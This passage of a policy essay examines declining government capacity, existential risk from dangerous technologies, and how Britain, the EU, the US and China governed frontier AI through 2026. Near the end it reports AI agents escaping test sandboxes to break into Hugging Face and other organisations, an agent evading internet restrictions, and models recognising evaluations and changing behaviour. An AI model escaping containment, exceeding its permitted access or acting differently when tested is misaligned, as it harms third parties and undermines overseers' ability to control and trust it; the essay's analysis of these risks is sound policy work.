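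However, some agencies should be closed. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly a route and what they could charge, which protected established airlines from competition. Congress voted to phase out these controls, the board closed in 1985, and average fares fell after adjusting for inflation. Sitaraman counters that deregulation in transport and other industries has often led to worse service and less competition. But a rule against ever closing an agency would protect the kind of outdated arrangement that Olson worried about. Closures are also common. David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had been terminated.

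The case of the Civil Aeronautics Board suggests how to close an agency without losing capacity that the government still needs. Congress debated the change, abolished the agency and its legal duties together, and transferred the remaining work to other departments over several years. Because agencies are easier to break than to build, closing one by mistake is usually worse than keeping it for another year while Congress decides, though this doesn't show that an agency is worth keeping.

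### The distrust loop

Poor performance and distrust can reinforce each other by reducing compliance as well as funding. Some evidence supports each link in this loop, but its quality is uneven.

An institution's performance affects how much people trust it. Early in the pandemic, American health officials advised the public against wearing masks, partly to save them for hospital staff, and then reversed their advice. Sitaraman thinks this and other poor messaging reduced the credibility of public health agencies. But trust also changes for reasons unrelated to performance, such as when it jumps after American presidential inaugurations.

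There is better evidence for the effect on compliance. In 1990 England and Wales replaced a local property tax with a poll tax, which charged most adults in an area the same amount. Many people thought it was unfair and refused to pay. The economists Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson found that evasion rose sharply and took years to fall back after the government abolished the tax in 1993. This shows that a habit of paying is hard to restore, although people were reacting to one unpopular tax rather than to bad government in general.

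The link from distrust to funding is weaker, at least for total spending. Federal spending has grown a lot while Americans' trust in their government has fallen. Distrust may matter more for agencies without a popular programme to protect them. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that the Internal Revenue Service's funding had fallen by about a fifth since 2010, after inflation, and that the share of individual tax returns it audited had fallen by 46 percent between 2010 and 2018. So cuts can clearly reduce an agency's performance. Republicans used a 2013 scandal over the agency's treatment of conservative groups to argue for less funding, but the cuts had begun before the scandal.

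The combined strength of the links determines whether the decline levels off or continues. Suppose performance falls by 10 points, and each fall causes another 40 percent as large. The total decline settles at about 17 points. At 90 percent, it settles at 100 points, and at 100 percent or more, it never settles. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but American trust has recovered several times since the 1960s, which suggests that it is usually below 100.

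Several things can stop the decline. A new government may win back some trust before it has improved anything. Many people judge a service by their own experience of it, so a well-run passport office can keep its good reputation even when the government's reputation falls. Programmes funded by a dedicated tax, such as Social Security pensions, depend less on the public mood.

Delay is the main difficulty for a government trying to reverse the loop. In his interview with Gultasli, Knudsen says many people in the Biden administration wanted to win back trust with better infrastructure and public services, but voters saw few results before the next election. He also says the populist right has advanced more slowly in European countries that kept stronger states. That would be evidence for the loop, but he gives no figures.

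### Where each theory predicts decline

The theories of ageing and those of outside pressure predict decline in different places.

| Cause of decline | Where capacity should fall | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interest groups, procedure and complexity | All long-stable societies | Poor for capacity in general, better for American construction |
| Polarised parties | Countries with distant parties and many veto players | Good for Congress |
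| Elite conflict | Countries with lagging wages, too many aspiring leaders and indebted governments | One successful forecast of unrest, little direct evidence on capacity |
| Neglect and outsourcing | Wherever leaders get little credit for good management | Good for the uneven state of American agencies |
| Dismantling | Countries whose leaders want to weaken agencies and face little resistance | Good for sudden losses, such as American foreign aid in 2025 |
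| Distrust loop | Countries where trust is already low | Mixed, because trust often recovers |

About as many countries have improved on the Berggruen index since 2000 as have declined, which is evidence against any cause that should reduce capacity everywhere. Neglect is a partial exception, because leaders in most democracies have some reason to put off maintenance, and doing so could produce a relative decline in many countries without lowering their scores.

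Polarisation fits the American record best, but it should do less harm in a country such as Britain, where few actors can block a change in policy. However, having so few checks would also make it easier for a British government to dismantle an agency.

Merit-based administrations help protect democracies from their own leaders, while the study that Kelemen and Knutsen summarise found no such protection from a large army or firm control of territory. Neglect and dismantling are therefore more dangerous together, because an administration that has already lost its best staff is less able to resist a leader who wants to take it over. Polarisation adds to the danger, since a deadlocked Congress can neither stop a president from emptying an agency nor pass a law to rebuild it.

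## Why would declining capacity matter more for a transformative technology?

When an agency loses its best engineers or a legislature deadlocks, people may suffer for years, but a later government can usually repair much of the damage. Some technologies might do harm that no later government could repair. The argument that declining capacity is especially dangerous for such technologies has four steps:

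1. Some technologies can do irreparable harm.
2. Preventing that harm takes collective action before it happens.
3. The capacity for such action is falling, or growing too slowly.
4. The chance of a disaster is therefore rising.

The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. But the argument also applies to lesser disasters, such as a nuclear war that most people survive.

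Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the shrinking capacity is the kind that would have prevented the disaster. It also doesn't follow if greater capacity would have brought the dangerous technology sooner.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

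Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled physics students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could probably have found the political will to confiscate glass and batteries, but only after explosions had destroyed several cities.

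The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

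- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

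Every country today is in this condition, including well-governed ones such as Denmark. So if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, there will be a capacity gap even without a decline, and restoring institutions to their best past level wouldn't close it. He thinks handling black balls in general would require constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. Narrower dangers may need much less. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.

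Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention, but this is only weak evidence that such inventions are rare, because nobody would be left to count a civilisation that had made one. The premise that some technologies can do irreparable harm doesn't depend on the full hypothesis. A large nuclear war could do such harm, even though nuclear weapons are hard to build.

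### Why control often comes late

Societies usually control a technology after it has done some harm, and this often works. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of cars. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. Over several decades, environmental controls have roughly kept pace with the growth of polluting activities. But this approach is safe only if the damage builds up gradually and nature can recover. It fails when the first serious accident is so destructive that society has no chance to correct the mistake.

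The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and the agencies that govern it. Legislatures deadlock, agencies may spend years writing a rule, and court cases drag on. As a result, some technologies are governed by obsolete rules and others by none. The problem would get worse if institutions slowed down (absolute decline) or if technology sped up and institutions didn't keep pace (relative decline).

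The Collingridge dilemma is a related problem about knowledge, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he thought that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his explanation that by then the technology has often become part of the "whole economics and social fabric". CFCs, for instance, had been sold for over forty years before scientists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer.

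A faster government would ease the pacing problem, but officials still wouldn't know what rules to write for a technology whose effects nobody understands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

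The dilemma isn't absolute. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about knowledge often fails because new technologies can do harm in familiar ways. Engineers can estimate the pollution from a new kind of factory if they know what it burns and what waste it produces. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the most contentious environmental problems have instead involved newly discovered ways of doing harm, often by substances already in wide use.

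Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge also proposed keeping technology under control by favouring decisions that people could reverse quickly and cheaply. Many small power stations, for example, are easier to change than a few huge ones with specialised infrastructure, though they may cost more to run. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to avoid decisions that they couldn't take in small steps. This is sensible advice for most technologies, but it requires institutions that will pay for alternatives they may never use, and it can't help a government whose rival has already taken a large step.

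### Power, wisdom and a century of risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. He dates the start of the most dangerous period to the first atomic test in July 1945, when people began to acquire the means to destroy themselves without becoming correspondingly careful or far-sighted. His rough personal judgement is that the existential risk over the century after 2020 is one in six, nearly all of it from human activity.

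The evidence that natural risks are small is stronger, because humans have survived them for so long. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. If the present risk is much higher than that, humans must have created most of it.

Ord claims a relative decline, and his argument may understate how much people have learned. Governments had no experience of nuclear weapons in 1945, but they later agreed to inspections and limits, and no country has used such a weapon in war since that year. Wisdom is also broader than capacity, since a government can be very good at carrying out reckless decisions.

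Small differences in yearly risk add up over a century. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent in the first year and then stays constant, grows by 2 percent a year, or shrinks by 2 percent a year.

| Yearly risk | Risk in the 100th year | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 20 years | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% | 98.0% | 90% |
| Grows 2% a year | 0.7% | 97.6% | 73% |
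| Shrinks 2% a year | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96% |

In the earlier example of relative decline, the task of governing grew by 3 percent a year and capacity by 1 percent. If risk is proportional to the task divided by capacity, the risk would grow by about 2 percent a year, and the chance of catastrophe over the century would be 27 percent instead of 10 percent. A society couldn't tell from its survival which path it was on, because the three paths have almost the same results after 20 years.

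In this example, a persistent trend matters much more than a temporary failure. If the constant risk doubled for four years under a bad government and then returned to normal, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. The loss could be much greater if those four years included a decision nobody could reverse.

The evidence only partly supports the premise that capacity is falling or growing too slowly. Average state capacity has barely changed since 2000. The clearest absolute declines are in American regulatory lawmaking, which affects many of the leading AI developers, and in nuclear arms control, which affects the two largest nuclear arsenals, so both matter a great deal here. Whether flat capacity elsewhere is enough depends on how fast the dangers are growing.

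### Could faster growth lower the risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists, argue that slower technological progress may not be safer, even if institutions can't keep up. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress leaves their yearly risk in place forever. Even at a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving for 5,000 years is under 1 percent, so long-term survival is possible only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. If later technologies would make the world safer, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. For example, if that period would last 100 years at the present pace, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, doubling the pace would cut it to 50 years and raise the chance of surviving it from 90 to 95 percent.

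In their main model, technology always adds danger and policy has to reduce it. Society can give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for a system that detects pandemics. The yearly risk is

risk = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and k, α and β are constants. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society gives up nothing, the risk doubles. If society instead gives up half of what it could now consume, it consumes as much as before, and the risk falls to half its original level.

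As people get richer, additional consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, permanent survival is possible only if the value of additional consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Using values from economic research and a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year, they find that the risk grows by 2 percent a year for about 25 more years and then slowly declines, and that the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

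However, this result depends on policy responding well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly, the yearly risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of permanent survival. Above a certain growth rate, the risk falls too slowly and that chance drops to zero.

The model assumes that institutions can govern well, so it doesn't refute the argument about declining capacity. Its planner chooses the best policy for the whole world and applies it immediately, without lobbyists, veto players or distrustful citizens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. They also don't present the model as a case against regulation, since growth lowers risk in it largely by leading society to adopt strict rules sooner.

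Rivalry between states is another reason to doubt that wealth would bring safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, argued that fear of conquest can drive a society to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. The nuclear arms race is an example.

The effect of faster growth is also less clear if the risk comes from developing technologies rather than having them. If each dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing them would avoid it. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the risk from development if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly risk. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate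 with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

### A few good agencies and emergency action

A country might need only a few competent organisations to govern a dangerous technology, and it could maintain those while the rest of its government declined. Nuclear power is good evidence for this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the United States has had only one large commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from radiation, although Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

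Nuclear power was relatively easy to control because it involved few facilities, which had skilled operators and several layers of safety equipment, and because almost everyone agreed that it needed strict rules. The same article lists AI and synthetic biology among the technologies that are too diffuse and poorly defined for this approach to work easily. This is only partly convincing for AI, because training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres that few companies can afford, so a regulator would have an obvious place to start. But once a company publishes a system for anyone to download, the regulator can no longer control who uses it.

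Scientists have also restrained themselves without much help from the state. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety rules. They could do this partly because their community was small and relied on public funding. The pause may have been good risk management, or the experiments may never have been dangerous.

Specialist agencies still depend on the government around them. Legislatures fund them, courts decide whether their orders are valid, and political leaders appoint the people who run them. The American staff cuts of 2025 show how quickly a government can remove experienced people. Although the capacity of a few agencies may matter more than the national average, a general decline can eventually weaken those agencies too.

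Another objection is that a government's everyday performance may not predict what it does in an emergency. Preparedness scores were poor predictors of how countries would cope with COVID-19. Congress acted quickly after the September 11 attacks despite its usual deadlock, so a deadlocked government may still be able to act when it has to.

Governments often act well in emergencies because everyone can see the danger. But to prevent irreparable harm, they must act earlier, when the danger looks speculative and the sacrifices needed to prevent it are certain. Polarised legislatures and neglected agencies are likely to perform worst in these conditions. Emergency programmes also rely on earlier work, as Operation Warp Speed relied on decades of publicly funded vaccine research. Governments' record in emergencies is still a good reason not to infer the chance of catastrophe from a country's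 score on a governance index.

### Capable states can build dangerous technology faster

The capacity that lets a state control a dangerous technology can also help it build one. After Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, the American government eventually took the warning seriously and built the bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom notes that spies in the American project helped, but that without them the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two. At the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads. A less capable American government might have delayed all this, though probably not forever.

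The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even clearer example. The 1972 treaty that banned such weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and they prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

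The Soviet state was good at carrying out decisions but bad at correcting them. It had no free press or independent legislature to expose its biological weapons programme, and other countries had no right to inspect it. By contrast, the United States ended its own programme in 1969, when President Nixon decided the country didn't need one. Open institutions don't guarantee restraint, as the Manhattan Project shows, but they give more people a chance to object.

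Falling capacity can also make an existing technology more dangerous. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind nuclear material, deadly pathogens and weapons scientists who often went unpaid, and the United States spent heavily to help secure them. A weaker Soviet Union might never have built these weapons, but once they existed, the country's collapse made theft more likely. So more capacity is not always safer, and the effect of losing it depends partly on which dangerous technologies already exist.

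### Six functions of governing a dangerous technology

Institutions need to perform at least six functions to govern a technology that could do irreparable harm. Past cases show how each can succeed or fail.

| Function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Finding out what people are building and what it can do | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991 |
| Judging | Working out how serious the danger is and what would reduce it | Biologists assessed the risks of combining DNA before resuming their experiments |
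| Deciding | Adopting a binding rule in time | Congress now rarely passes major regulatory laws |
| Enforcing | Making people and companies obey | Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers of a banned CFC |
| Coordinating | Getting other states to accept and keep similar limits | New START expired without a replacement |
| Revising | Changing the rule as knowledge and technology change | The parties to the Montreal Protocol turned a 50 percent cut into a phase-out |

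Seeing and judging depend on specialists who understand the particular technology, and the main governance indices don't measure whether a country has them. A country could therefore score high on state capacity and still lack the people it needs.

The functions also depend on one another. A legislature is unlikely to revise a rule if nobody has noticed that it isn't working, and a state won't accept limits on its weapons if it can't check that its rivals obey them.

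Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an extreme form of this dependence, in which an AI system far more capable than any human holds some of the powers of government. People might want to demand explanations from it, challenge its decisions or shut it down. All three safeguards require people to understand what the system is doing, so they could all fail together. A regulator that relies on AI companies to report what their systems can do has a milder version of this problem, because one misleading report could distort its risk assessment, rules and enforcement.

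## How well are governments governing advanced AI at present?

Governments have made faster progress in testing advanced AI than in controlling it. Britain, the European Union and the United States have each set up a public body to examine the most capable systems since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only the European body can compel a company to do anything, and it gained its main powers in August 2026. The American body has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

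Governments have made the most progress in seeing and judging, two of the six functions of governing a dangerous technology. They have done less well at deciding, enforcing and revising, and worst at coordinating. Weak institutions explain only part of this record, because some leaders don't want stricter rules.

### Who tests the most capable systems

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government gave it £240 million that year. Its annual budget is about £66 million, which according to Mint makes it the world's best-funded agency of its kind. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

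The institute has produced useful knowledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports the institute's finding that frontier systems could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other governments can run similar tests.

Staff at the British AI institute can examine only what companies choose to show them. The institute can't demand information, require changes or block a release, and if a company refuses to let it test a system, nobody has to tell Parliament. Ministers created it without passing a law, and they changed its mandate twice in 15 months. Rost rated six arrangements, five for governing AI and one for nuclear material, on a scale from "strong" to "failing". Because the institute lacks these legal powers, Rost rated it "failing" on the power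 to correct or stop a system, though the ratings are one author's judgement.

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's unit for evaluating frontier systems had 36 staff in July. A *New York Times* article carried by The Indian Express put the number at about 40 in September. The Commission did not appoint the 60 scientists who are supposed to advise on frontier systems until June. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI law, but that sum covers much more than frontier systems.

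The American centre is the weakest of the three, although the United States has the most companies to examine. It is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

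In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

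Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the staff's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Even if the centre does good work in private, Congress and the public can't use its findings without seeing them.

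None of the three bodies is fully independent. British ministers can change the institute's mandate, and the Commission that enforces the EU's rules also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. In the United States, a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, though the president could still leave it without a director.

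Money alone also doesn't make an overseer effective. In 2022, the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the office had filled only three of the ten posts it was authorised to fill, according to a Government Accountability Office audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

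Tests can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but even a well-staffed tester can't prove that it lacks one. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being tested, and he notes that such models can then change their behaviour. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem when they count centrifuges.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

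The EU has gone furthest in making and enforcing rules for AI. Its AI Act is the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, and it sets stricter duties for riskier uses. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are an example.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
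| February 2025 | The first bans apply, including one on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Companies that provide general-purpose models acquire legal duties |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the Act and postpones the duties for high-risk uses |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent applies |
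| December 2027 and August 2028 | The duties for high-risk uses apply |

Companies that provide general-purpose models therefore had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that breaks one of the Act's outright bans risks a fine of up to 7 percent of turnover.

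The AI Office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. It asked more of companies whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. But a request for information is only a first step. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party group as the Commission's president, has said enforcement is not at the level he would like.

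The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, are much further behind. For most uses, the July amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, according to the amendment, the duties were postponed because the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance.

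Member states had until August 2025 to name those authorities. Sixteen missed the deadline, according to a November Politico report cited in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Ten had made only provisional decisions, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen any authority. Austria and Belgium were late even though both are rich and well administered.

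The same amendment shows that the EU can revise its law. It added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, which started to apply just over four months after the amendment entered into force. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. This revision was unusually easy because the harm was obvious and few people defended the apps, whereas the dangers of frontier AI are harder to agree on.

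### How much AI changed while Europe made its law

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

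That is at least a 274-fold increase, or just over eight doublings, all between the Act's proposal and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. At METR's average rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, task length would double nearly ten times over that full period of five years and three months.

The count is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software. Succeeding half the time is also far from doing a job dependably. The measure is weak evidence of danger, since a system could become better at programming without becoming more likely to cause harm.

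A good law also doesn't need rewriting each time AI improves. When ChatGPT appeared, the Act was still a draft aimed at uses such as facial recognition, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to weak and strong models alike, so the Act hasn't necessarily fallen behind with each of the eight doublings.

But rapid progress can undermine a law's assumptions. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. That made sense when a model could do little harm until customers had it, but in 2026 models did harm during testing.

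### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that can carry out many steps with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

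Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a government noticed either problem first. Officials apparently learned of the breaches at about the same time as the public, which in Anthropic's case could be three months after the first breach. Private organisations, including METR, carried out the first outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack.

Companies also decided how to respond. OpenAI paused some training in August. It announced a broader pause in September after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it later shelved a planned release. These pauses show that a company can stop when it is alarmed. But OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and its rivals have no duty to pause.

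The Hugging Face attack happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Those powers might not have helped, because the models were still in testing. According to the *New York Times* article, it was unclear how enforcement would apply to the breach.

Chatham House suggests that durable rules for AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. The July attack is a small test of this idea. It was a serious warning but killed nobody, and by early December Congress had not passed a law in response. However, a warning may take longer than five months to change the law, and the newly elected Congress does not take office until January 2027.

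### American rules for AI

Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing". According to the Associated Press, his administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies comply.

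Some states have binding rules. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. These laws should help officials learn of accidents sooner, but they mainly require disclosure. Neither creates a body that must approve a frontier model before release.

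The strictest federal AI rules restrict exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, but the government has applied them unevenly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, some of which the Pentagon now lists as military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping China obtain such chips. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

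Congress has had the chance to do more. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public because it was extremely good at finding flaws in software. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read the warning and crossed the House floor that day to talk to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. They quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. But other members wanted to wait until after the elections or didn't want to regulate an industry that Trump wanted to leave free. Companies lobbied heavily, members argued over details, and five months later no vote was expected soon.

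The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte's support. The new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, and let states keep stricter laws.

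If all 56 Democratic senators back a bill, they still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, they need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override him. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that favours strict rules for AI, thinks Democrats could probably overcome a filibuster but would find it very hard to override a veto at the present level of concern.

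Congress can get around a veto by adding measures to bills that keep the government running, such as the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. 80,000 Hours suggests using such a bill to fund CAISSI properly. Committees can also make company staff answer questions under oath. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents by calling contacts in industry and the intelligence services. That may help in an emergency, but it is an informal substitute for the kind of expert staff Congress lost when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

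Public opinion is unlikely to be the main obstacle to governing AI. 80,000 Hours cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Only 2 percent think AI is advancing too slowly. But people can support a rule in a poll without caring much about it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, and 80,000 Hours ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the voters' backlash.

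### Coordination between governments

Governments began discussing frontier AI together in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that both the United States and China attended. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, led to a network of national AI institutes that would test systems together. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and the United States later withdrew from joint testing commitments. India hosted another summit in 2026, but none of the four produced a binding limit on AI.

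The most important relationship is between the United States and China, which lead the world in AI. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026 but didn't agree on safety protocols. The next day the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The American government calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it an AI dialogue in its statement.

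A channel for incidents is useful even between rivals because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either may build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a shared aim, inspections and some means of enforcement, while the US-China dialogue so far has none of these.

Chatham House thinks an enforceable international agreement on AI is out of reach at present. The American government sees no reason to accept international limits on companies it could regulate at home. China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. Verification would be hard even if both countries wanted it, because inspectors can't prove that an AI system lacks an ability.

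Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 more countries and backed by the EU, to create an international body to monitor AI safety. It could collect evidence and set standards that others might later adopt. But the signatories don't directly control the leading American and Chinese developers, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

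### Missing capacity or political choice

A government may fail to govern AI because it can't or because its leaders don't want to. Looking at the AI projects those leaders strongly support can help us tell which. Those projects should also struggle if institutions lack capacity, but should go well if leaders are choosing not to pursue oversight.

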